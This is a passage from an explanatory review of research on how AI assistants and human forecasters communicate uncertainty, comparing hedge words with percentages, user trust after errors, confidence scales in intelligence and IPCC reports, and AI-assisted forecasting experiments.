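The individual values can't be taken literally, because the team fitted them on only 300 questions from each dataset and many phrases probably appeared just a few times. Read literally, the last row would mean that GPT-4o was wrong whenever it wrote "likely". "Because" and "can" get the same value as "very likely", although neither expresses a degree of confidence. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" gets 99.7% and "highly likely" gets 0.8%, which looks like the result of sparse data.

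The results for whole datasets are more reliable. When the team scored each reply using the human readings, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on primary-school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41 because its more confident wording went slightly more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Using fitted values instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6. So hedges read in the ordinary way carry some information, but how much depends on the subject. The test is also artificial because the models were told to include hedges, and a model may use a word differently when nobody has asked for it.

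This study therefore doesn't contradict the August one, because one measured what number a model assigns to a word it is shown, and the other measured how often the model is right when it uses the word. A model that does well on the first measure may still do poorly on the second.

A reader and a model can agree on what "likely" means and still overestimate how often a statement is true. In an invented case, an assistant without search answers questions about 100 officials and writes that each is "likely" still in office. When a researcher asks what "likely" means, it answers 72%, the human average in the health review. But its information is 18 months old, and 40% of officials in these posts leave each year, so only about 46 of the 100 remain (0.6^1.5 ≈ 0.46). A reader who interprets "likely" as the model does will assign a probability of 0.72 to statements that are true 46% of the time.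 That reader's expected Brier score is about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 they would get by assigning 0.5 to every statement.

Conversely, a model might translate "likely" as 90% but use it only for statements that turn out to be true 72% of the time. It would do badly on a vocabulary test but still serve human readers well. For someone relying on a hedge in an answer, how often such statements turn out to be true matters more than how the model defines the word. The definition matters when the model reads somebody else's hedge, such as when it summarizes a weather forecast or a doctor's letter. Faithful expression, covered earlier, is a separate requirement because it compares the wording with the model's internal confidence.

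None of these studies measured how often "likely" is right about facts that changed after a model's cutoff. SciQ and the mathematics problems have fixed answers, so even a precise table of fitted values would not show how often "likely" is right about who currently holds an office.

### Words or numbers

Putting the number next to the word reduces misreading considerably. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four formats and measured the percentage overlap between each person's range for a word and the official range.

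| Format | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% |
| Word with a link to a table | 39% |
| Word with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up used it even once. This suggests that if a developer published a scale for an assistant's hedges on a help page, few users would interpret the hedges differently.

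Whether the word or the number comes first may also matter. The food safety guidance describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues compared the phrases "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". With the word first, people still tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. With the number first, their answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one.

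Most readers seem to want probabilities in numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. Speakers often prefer words. Vogel and colleagues cite an early finding that physicians liked to give probabilities in words while their patients wanted numbers.

The main argument for using words instead of numbers is that a number can look more exact than the evidence behind it. When the director of a Canadian intelligence unit introduced numbers in 2004, members of the unit objected that readers might think somebody had calculated them. Wintle and colleagues report that the staff got used to the numbers and that analysts' judgements received closer attention. The objection is stronger for a language model, which can write "73%" without calculating anything. In the logic puzzles described earlier, a small model's confidence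 scores were also less reliable than its words.

Readers who see "likely" will turn it into some number, and the assistant can't control which. If it says "about 70%" instead, they start from the same figure, and someone can later check how often such statements came true. The number alone doesn't specify what the 70% refers to, so it works best with a few words that name the event.

For the official, an assistant could write "about a 70% chance of still being in office, and about 30% that someone else now has the post". This puts the numbers first and describes both outcomes, so the sentence doesn't emphasize only one. The evidence for each choice comes from human reports, and none of these studies tested the two together in an assistant's replies. Kejriwal suggests a further step when the user supplies the hedge. If a doctor asks an assistant to email patients that side effects are "unlikely",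 the assistant could first ask what the doctor means by the word.

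## From reading to belief, reliance and blame

A user who understands what "about 70%" means must still decide whether to believe it and whether to act on it. Later, the user may learn whether the official was in office and judge the assistant by that. Researchers have run experiments on each step, mostly with medical and quiz questions whose answers don't change from month to month.

### What users can tell from an explanation

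The *calibration gap* is the difference between users' calibration error and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is the same comparison for AUROC.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. These models date from 2022 to 2024. Participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the team computed from token probabilities.

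The table shows the results for the 122 participants who read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their calibration error, about 0.29 for GPT-3.5's answers, was also much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better.

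The choice of questions explains some of this overestimation. The team picked questions to cover low as well as high internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that answers most everyday questions correctly would reasonably expect a higher score. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, because a person can overrate a model in general and still notice which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

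The other 179 participants read explanations of three lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates closely followed the opening words and also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had about 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the hedge. The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. An assistant that adds a paragraph about the official's career may therefore make a user more confident, even if the paragraph gives no evidence about whether the official has resigned since the cutoff.

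Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the opening words matched the model's internal confidence. They filtered their existing data rather than building such an assistant, keeping only the estimates for which the opening happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. Some narrowing was almost certain, since participants followed the wording and internal confidence predicted which answers were right. The result doesn't show how people would treat an assistant whose hedges they had found dependable for a month. They might rely on the hedges more or stop noticing them.

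Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence also did not make participants' own answers more accurate, even though their estimates were better. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after reading the model's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful but knows nothing else about the subject has no better answer to replace it with. A user asking about a neighbour's salary is in much the same position.

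### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A hedge is more useful to people who can check the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated these answers in July 2023, and the team chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

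One group saw plain answers. In the two hedged groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems". The last column gives people's willingness to use the system, on a five-point scale.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
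| "It's not clear" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

Only the "I'm not sure" group differed reliably from the plain group in agreement and accuracy. This is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, agreement fell more for answers that began with "It's not clear" (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than for those that began with "I'm not sure" (from 79.5% to 73.4%), and only the first drop was significant.

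The hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check the answers. In the "I'm not sure" group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The team had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. If participants had simply agreed less often, regardless of whether the answer was right, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones.

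The same group was right 73.6% of the time when the system's answer had no hedge and 75.7% of the time when it had one. The plain group was right 63.9% of the time. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that seeing "I'm not sure" a few times made people more careful with everything the system told them. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that source-checking rose from 30% to 70% with the same phrase, though they tested only six people.

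If the hedge was useful because users checked the answer, it should help less with questions whose answers they can't look up, such as who will win next year's election.

The group without any AI did best, largely because of the test's design. When the AI was right, 88.5% of answers in the plain group were correct, compared with 77.9% in the group without AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, plain answers would help overall once the system was right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, its errors would mislead many people. The hedge "I'm not sure" reduced this harm, but people who saw it on a wrong answer still did worse than people with no AI.

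Participants also explained the two hedges differently. Those who saw "It's not clear" were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%), while those who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the system's own limits (20.7% vs. 7.4%). For an assistant without search, the second explanation is correct.

### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

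A reply often contains several claims, and a single hedge doesn't show which of them is weak. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether a more detailed display helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions of the same kind, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. All the answers came from GPT-4o mini, so the results are about a 2024 model.

One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third saw the answer as a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw red shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability.

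| Display | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures people about particular parts of the text. When only a few words on a page are red, the rest may look as if it has been checked.

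It has not passed any such test. A token's probability can be low because a synonym was also likely, and high only because the training text strongly favoured that word. Every word in "The official is still in office" could be unshaded a year after the official resigned.

The diagram of arguments, by contrast, hardly changed agreement but led people to check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and ran a web search on 25%, compared with 34%. The team thinks participants treated the diagram itself as a form of checking. Similarly, the interviewee mentioned earlier took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked.

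These effects can't be attributed to the level of detail alone, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the team computed the uncertainty. The team used token probabilities for the word-level display and the model's own stated percentages for the other two. The rise in agreement was also only just statistically significant. But no display made people more accurate, and two changed behaviour in ways that a designer trying to encourage caution would not want. The single percentage for the whole answer, which is closest to "about 70%", lowered people's confidence in their own answers and had no clear effect on agreement. One participant who saw it wrote, "At around 50%, I had to really dig".

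### Eighty-five per cent or thirty

People say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. 79% thought it important to know when the chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions. About four in five had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past month. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common.

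A month later, the team ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw no sign of confidence and some saw only source icons. The rest saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which was a label, a speech bubble, a sentence about how far sources agreed, or a percentage (85% or 30%).

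On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average with a high indicator and 3.62 with a low one, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even the lower average was above the middle of the scale. These averages pool all four kinds of indicator, so they don't show the effect of switching from 85% to 30% alone, though the analysis found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of indicator.

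Whether the answer was right made almost the same difference, again about 3.77 against 3.62. The label and the answer's content therefore each influenced participants only a little, and by about the same amount.

The small effect is hard to reconcile with the strong response to "I am not sure" in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. In that experiment, the hedge opened the reply, and participants spent the whole session estimating how likely answers were to be right. Participants in the screenshot experiment saw one example and had no decision to make. Users about to act on a reply may pay more attention than the screenshot participants, but they rarely concentrate on the wording as much as the participants in the Steyvers experiment did. The effect of "about 70%" in ordinary use probably lies between the effects found in the two experiments.

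Most of the team's eight interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw labels. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since half of the answers were wrong.

The participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it was not, and the kind of indicator no longer mattered. A wrong answer reduced trust more when it came with a high indicator than with a low one, but the difference was modest. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. Part of this gap may exist because the high indicator had raised trust at the start, leaving it further to fall.

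### When the 30% happens

Suppose the assistant says there is a 70% chance that the official is still in office, and the user then learns that the official left in the spring. Many people would call the assistant wrong, even though three in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated assistant rates at 70% will be false.

One such case is still evidence about the assistant, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant is calibrated or that its confident statements are right only half the time. After a 70% statement proves false, the probability that the assistant is calibrated falls from 0.50 to

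0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38

If the assistant had said 95%, the probability would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. It is therefore reasonable to lose more trust after a confident error, as participants did in the screenshot experiment, but a miss at 70% doesn't prove that the number was wrong.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark describe this mistake for the word "unlikely" in *When unlikely outcomes occur*. People typically take the word to mean about 20%, so an "unlikely" event should happen one time in five, but when one does happen, they may think the forecast was wrong. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, the same researchers compared forecasts in words, in numbers and in both. They asked how credible the forecaster was and whether people would evacuate. The format made no difference until participants learned the outcome. After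 an event that had been given a low probability happened, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely".

Jenkins (2018) proposes an explanation based on the direction of a phrase (see the previous section). "Unlikely" is a negative phrase, so a speaker who uses it seems to have pointed the wrong way when the event happens. But people tend to read a number such as 20% as pointing towards the event.

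Numbers don't always earn a speaker more credibility than words. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, reproduced the advantage of numbers for low-probability events that happened. When such events did not happen, words earned more credibility, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. If a calibrated forecaster uses "unlikely" for 20%, four in five of those events will not happen, which is the outcome that favours words. Over many forecasts, the better format for the speaker's reputation depends on the sizes of the two effects, and it may not be the format readers understand better.

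In the official's case, the fact was already settled when the assistant replied. A user may complain that 70% was too high, although one outcome is weak evidence for that, or that the assistant could have looked up the answer. The second complaint can be fair even if 70% was the right number for the information the assistant had. Only the first complaint could apply to a forecast of next year's election.

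### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Even if people punish misses, an adviser may not need to sound certain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people predicted uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a probability or a range, or for saying that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

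In one exception mentioned in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the research, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". When people chose directly between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. In later work by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants tended to choose an adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't significant in every study.

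These findings separate doubt about the event from doubt about the adviser, and the medical experiment shows something similar for an AI. People were less willing to use the system when it said "I'm not sure", but not when it said "It's not clear". The difference between the two phrases was statistically significant for willingness to use the system, but not for agreement or accuracy.

Saying "about 70%" should therefore reduce users' goodwill toward an assistant only slightly, and less than saying "I'm not sure" does. So a developer who tunes an assistant on user ratings has a reason to remove "I'm not sure". But in the medical experiment, only the group that saw this phrase clearly became more accurate. User ratings are a poor way to choose between hedges if the less popular one makes people check the answer.

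### The same number from an AI and from a person

Most research on uncertain advice predates chatbots, so it matters whether people give the same number a different weight when it comes from an AI. Researchers can estimate this weight by asking for a forecast before and after the advice:

final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × advice

Here w is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, estimated w for 69 participants in a university course, who played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers had fixed all the advice beforehand, and the source given for it was only a label.

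| Labelled source | Weight on advice | 95% interval | Average share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's own AI system | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

The personal assistant and the human expert have the same estimated weight, and the three intervals overlap heavily. The last column gives a second measure, which averages how far each person moved from their first forecast towards the advice. On this measure the order reverses, and the human expert ranks highest. The first measure counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's own forecast, so which source appears to have the most influence depends on the measure used.

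All participants also saw the sources in the same order, with different tasks for each source, so any difference between sources might come from the tasks. The experiment provides no good evidence that people treat an AI's number differently from a person's, but its intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable difference in either direction.

The advice consisted of quantities rather than probabilities, but the formula gives a sense of scale. A user who starts at 0.50 and reads "about 70%" would end at 0.61 with a weight of 0.55 and at 0.63 with a weight of 0.65. Even the extremes of the three intervals, 0.36 and 0.79, give only 0.57 and 0.66. Under this rule, a user who starts with a strong opinion may move less or more than the assistant's evidence warrants, whoever the source is.

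In practice, users have a better reason than the label to treat a person and an AI system differently, because the person may have read this week's news.

### Telling users that the AI has no live data

None of the experiments in this section told participants that the AI lacked live data. They varied how sure the system sounded, how much text it wrote or how it displayed its confidence. They therefore can't show whether a statement such as "I can't look this up, and my information is 18 months old" changes what people believe or do.

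The closest evidence is about more general warnings. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Luise Metzger and others in which disclaimers about a language model's limits reduced excessive trust. They also point out that the major chatbots already display warnings everywhere that they can make mistakes, and that people often accept wrong answers anyway. A warning shown under every reply doesn't help users decide which replies to doubt.

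An access disclaimer could work better if the assistant used it only where it mattered, such as for officeholders and prices but not for the capital of France. Unlike "I'm not sure", it also gives a reason for the doubt.

Whether the user then checks depends partly on how much effort it takes. In later rounds of the city-manager game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice. They tried in 54% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 42% when it had ten, although the task and the order also changed. A disclaimer with a link to the ministry's page would probably lead more people to check than one that only recommends checking.

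When an assistant adds a disclaimer to a percentage, users may adjust for something the percentage already includes. Suppose the assistant has allowed for 18 months of possible change and replies "about 70%, but my information is 18 months old". A user may take 70% as the probability at the cutoff and discount it again for the same 18 months, ending near 50%. If 70% was right, this adds 0.20² = 0.04 to the user's expected Brier score. The assistant could avoid the ambiguity by writing "about 70%, after allowing for the 18 months since my information ends". An experiment could compare both wordings with the bare percentage, using questions about facts that may have changed.

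## How likely, and on how much evidence

An assistant can tell the user that its 70% already allows for 18 months of possible change, but the user still won't know how much information the estimate is based on. That amount, the *strength of evidence*, can differ greatly between two equal estimates.

### Seven in ten and 700 in 1,000

Suppose one assistant has information about ten comparable officials, seven of whom were still in office after 18 months. Another has information about 1,000, of whom 700 were still in office. Both answer "about 70%". Each then learns of five more officials, all of whom have left.

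| Cases behind the estimate | Estimate | Typical error from sample size | After five contrary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 14 points | 7/15, or 47% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 1.4 points | 700/1,005, or 69.7% |

If the user has to decide before learning anything more, the strength of the evidence hardly matters. Either way, the best estimate is a 30% chance of writing to the wrong person. The strength of the evidence matters when more information might arrive, because it affects how much the user should revise the estimate and whether looking for more information is worth the effort.

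A large sample can still mislead if it is old. If 30% of officials leave within 18 months, the probability that five in a row do so is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Someone who estimated 30% from 1,000 older cases and then saw five such departures in a row should suspect that something has changed, perhaps the government, and not just adjust the estimate by a third of a percentage point.

Both assistants also lack recent information about this particular official. Suppose the ministry's website names somebody else, which is 50 times as likely if the official has left as if they are still in office. By Bayes' rule, both estimates then fall from 70% to about 4%, and the extra 990 cases make no difference. No search today would do much to change a 70% chance, based on decades of weather records, that a given day next June will be dry. Both estimates would appear in a reply as 70%, although a minute's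 search could greatly change only the one about the official.

### Two ratings in intelligence reports

US intelligence analysts rate likelihood and strength of evidence separately. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, requires fixed terms for likelihood in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. That confidence depends on the sources, the logic and their understanding of the topic. They should name the causes of uncertainty, including how current the information is, and, where appropriate, indicators that would change the judgement.

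An analyst might write: "The official is likely still in office. We have low confidence in this judgement because our latest information is 18 months old." These are two sentences because the standards forbid combining a confidence level and a likelihood in a single sentence. A reader who saw "We have high confidence that the official is likely still in office" could easily take "high confidence" to mean that the official is almost certainly there.

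In a research note with information up to April 2019, the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) found that the rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". One analyst thought colleagues were trying to convey "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

The two ratings are also hard to separate because the same evidence affects both. In NIU's example, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and have moderate confidence in this, but not that it will "almost certainly" invade and have low confidence, because weak evidence about the case can't justify near certainty. An extreme base rate can, however. Invasions are rare, so someone who knows nothing about either country can still say that Sylvania almost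 certainly won't invade tomorrow.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that "confidence" covers the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate, and that analysts should report these separately. In the official's case, the turnover figures may be reliable and informed people may roughly agree on them, yet one web page could overturn the estimate. A single label such as "moderate confidence" can't express these differences.

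### Two scales in climate reports

The IPCC has a confidence scale alongside its likelihood words. It runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines the strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement among scientists. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, explain that when IPCC authors give the likelihood of an event, their confidence should be high or very high, and they don't have to state it.

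Under that rule, an assistant with old information would probably not give a 70% chance that the official is still in office. It might instead write "still in office (medium confidence)", which leaves the user to guess the probability. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, such a label after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

Kause and colleagues asked experts who contribute to the reports what ranges of probability they attached to "likely" and "very unlikely". The experts gave wider ranges when the phrase came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". The official range for "likely" is the same at every confidence level, though widening it when confidence is lower is a reasonable way to combine the scales. Janzwood also found persistent confusion about the scales when interviewing IPCC authors for *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020).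 According to Kause and colleagues, some authors treat the scales as interchangeable, while others see confidence as a judgement about the quality of the likelihood estimate. Given this confusion among authors, readers are unlikely to keep the scales apart.

### Ranges, reasons and updates

Forecasters can also show the strength of their evidence without a formal scale. Some give a range, and many explain their reasons. They may also revise the number when news arrives, and a forecast that drops from 70% to 40% after one report was probably based on little evidence. An assistant without search gets no news, so if the user asks again a week later, it can at most allow for changes that might have happened during that week.

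The range of opinion among forecasters is another clue to how much evidence supports a probability, but an ambiguous one. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after participants saw a new trial's results and one another's forecasts. The participants may have responded to better evidence or moved towards the group.

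Forecasters' written reasons contain information about their accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with reasons from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones.

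On the forecasts that people also rated, their ratings predicted accuracy less well than the model's score did from the same text, with a correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.23. People's ratings closely followed the text's length, which had almost no relation to a single forecast's accuracy. In a second dataset, their ratings did about as well as the model's score on single forecasts, so the gap may depend on the setting.

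### One number and many reasons

AI forecasters usually give one number, sometimes with a long explanation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised systems that research a question first now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system answered 7%, with four groups of reasons and 212 sources. A rival system answered 8.8%. A human *superforecaster*, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, answered 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

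The user can tell from the human's range that part of the uncertainty comes from the wording. The 7% doesn't show whether another day of research might change it to 3% or 20%, though the reasons include mixed evidence and poor data on colds. The agreement between the two AI answers is also weaker support than it looks, since both systems may have read many of the same pages.

*Astral Codex Ten* predicts that people will more readily accept an exact figure, such as 11%, from an AI than from a person. The city-manager experiment in the previous section found no clear difference between the two sources, but it did not test whether the exactness of the number matters.

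There is less evidence about the quality of AI explanations. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a language model to score AI forecasters' reasons on five dimensions, including analysis of uncertainty. GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on combining evidence, but only 0.20 higher on analysing uncertainty. Human raters agreed with the AI judge to within half a point on average, out of a maximum of 4, so this check is too coarse to confirm a gap of 0.20.

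Karvetski and colleagues scored human explanations on a different scale, so we can't tell from the two studies whether people or AI systems explain the strength of their evidence better. The patterns that identify good human forecasters may also be less useful for judging AI systems, because a model can include a base rate in every reply whether or not it used one.

Generated reasons can also persuade people when the answer is poor. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), supporting arguments written by language models raised people's plausibility ratings for implausible answers to common-sense questions and lowered them for highly plausible correct answers. A list of reasons is therefore a poor substitute for a direct statement of how much the assistant knows.

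### A distribution in place of a point

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for expressing a forecast as a distribution instead of a single number. A language model first produces a percentage. A second, much smaller model takes the question and this percentage and produces a distribution over the possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the new forecast, and its variance measures the uncertainty about that forecast.

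The curves are built from Beta distributions, whose parameters α and β work roughly like counts of cases for and against:

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1)

Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Five contrary cases would lower the mean of Beta(30, 20) to 55% (30/55) and the mean of Beta(3, 2) to 30% (3/10).

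A model can't learn which of these curves to use from outcomes alone, because each event either happens or doesn't, and the training penalty for a wrong forecast depends only on the curve's mean. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the small model to match human forecasts. They used the spread among individual forecasters for questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and how the price moved over time for questions from Polymarket, a betting market.

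This spread is only a proxy for strength of evidence, since a hundred forecasters who have all read the same unreliable poll may agree closely. Still, on 1,614 test questions, the variance predicted forecasting errors more consistently than the original models' stated confidence did. Part of this result is arithmetic, because the variance and the expected Brier score both contain mean × (1 − mean) and so tend to be larger for forecasts near 50%. Comparing wide and narrow curves with the same mean would be a stricter test.

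### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether an assistant without live data can help people forecast. They asked 991 people on November 21, 2023 to predict six quantities for December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the dollar's price in roubles. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access and whose training data ended in April 2023.

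One group used an assistant whose instructions described good forecasting practice, including base rates and uncertainty intervals. A second group used an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that did not give forecasts. The table shows average errors, scaled by the spread of errors in the control group.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
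|---|---|---|
| Good practice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

People who used the good-practice assistant made errors 24% lower than the control group's, and people who used the biased one made errors 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. This is surprising, because the good-practice assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions. For migrants arriving in Europe by sea, its forecast was 20% too high and the biased assistant's was 471% too high.

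The Bitcoin question explains much of the puzzle. It was about the network's computing power, a very large number that some participants may have confused with the coin's price. The biased assistant tended to give high numbers, which helped on this question. Without it, errors were 41% below the control group's with the good-practice assistant and 29% below with the biased one, but the team made this comparison only after seeing the data.

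Even a poor assistant may help someone who doesn't know the right order of magnitude. The experiment doesn't show that stating ranges made the difference, or that AI help is better than none, since every group had a chatbot.

A shared assistant can also affect the accuracy of a group's median forecast, because errors that many people take from the same source don't cancel out. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.28 in the group with the biased assistant and 0.15 in the control group, but across all six questions the biased assistant's group had the smaller error. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd.

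How people use the assistant may also matter. In a small pilot, Ming (2026) sorted 42 people by how they had worked with an AI on Polymarket questions (*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*).

| Way of forecasting | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopting the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Using the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
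| Reasoning back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |

Those who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Perhaps they took its agreement as independent evidence when it had only elaborated on their own idea. But the groups are tiny, and Ming formed them afterwards, so the people in them may have differed in other ways. It is also odd that those who mostly adopted the AI's answers scored much worse than the models did alone.

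### What readers do with a range

Adding a numerical range to an estimate lowers trust only slightly. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text with an estimate of UK unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows their trust on seven-point scales.

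| What participants saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

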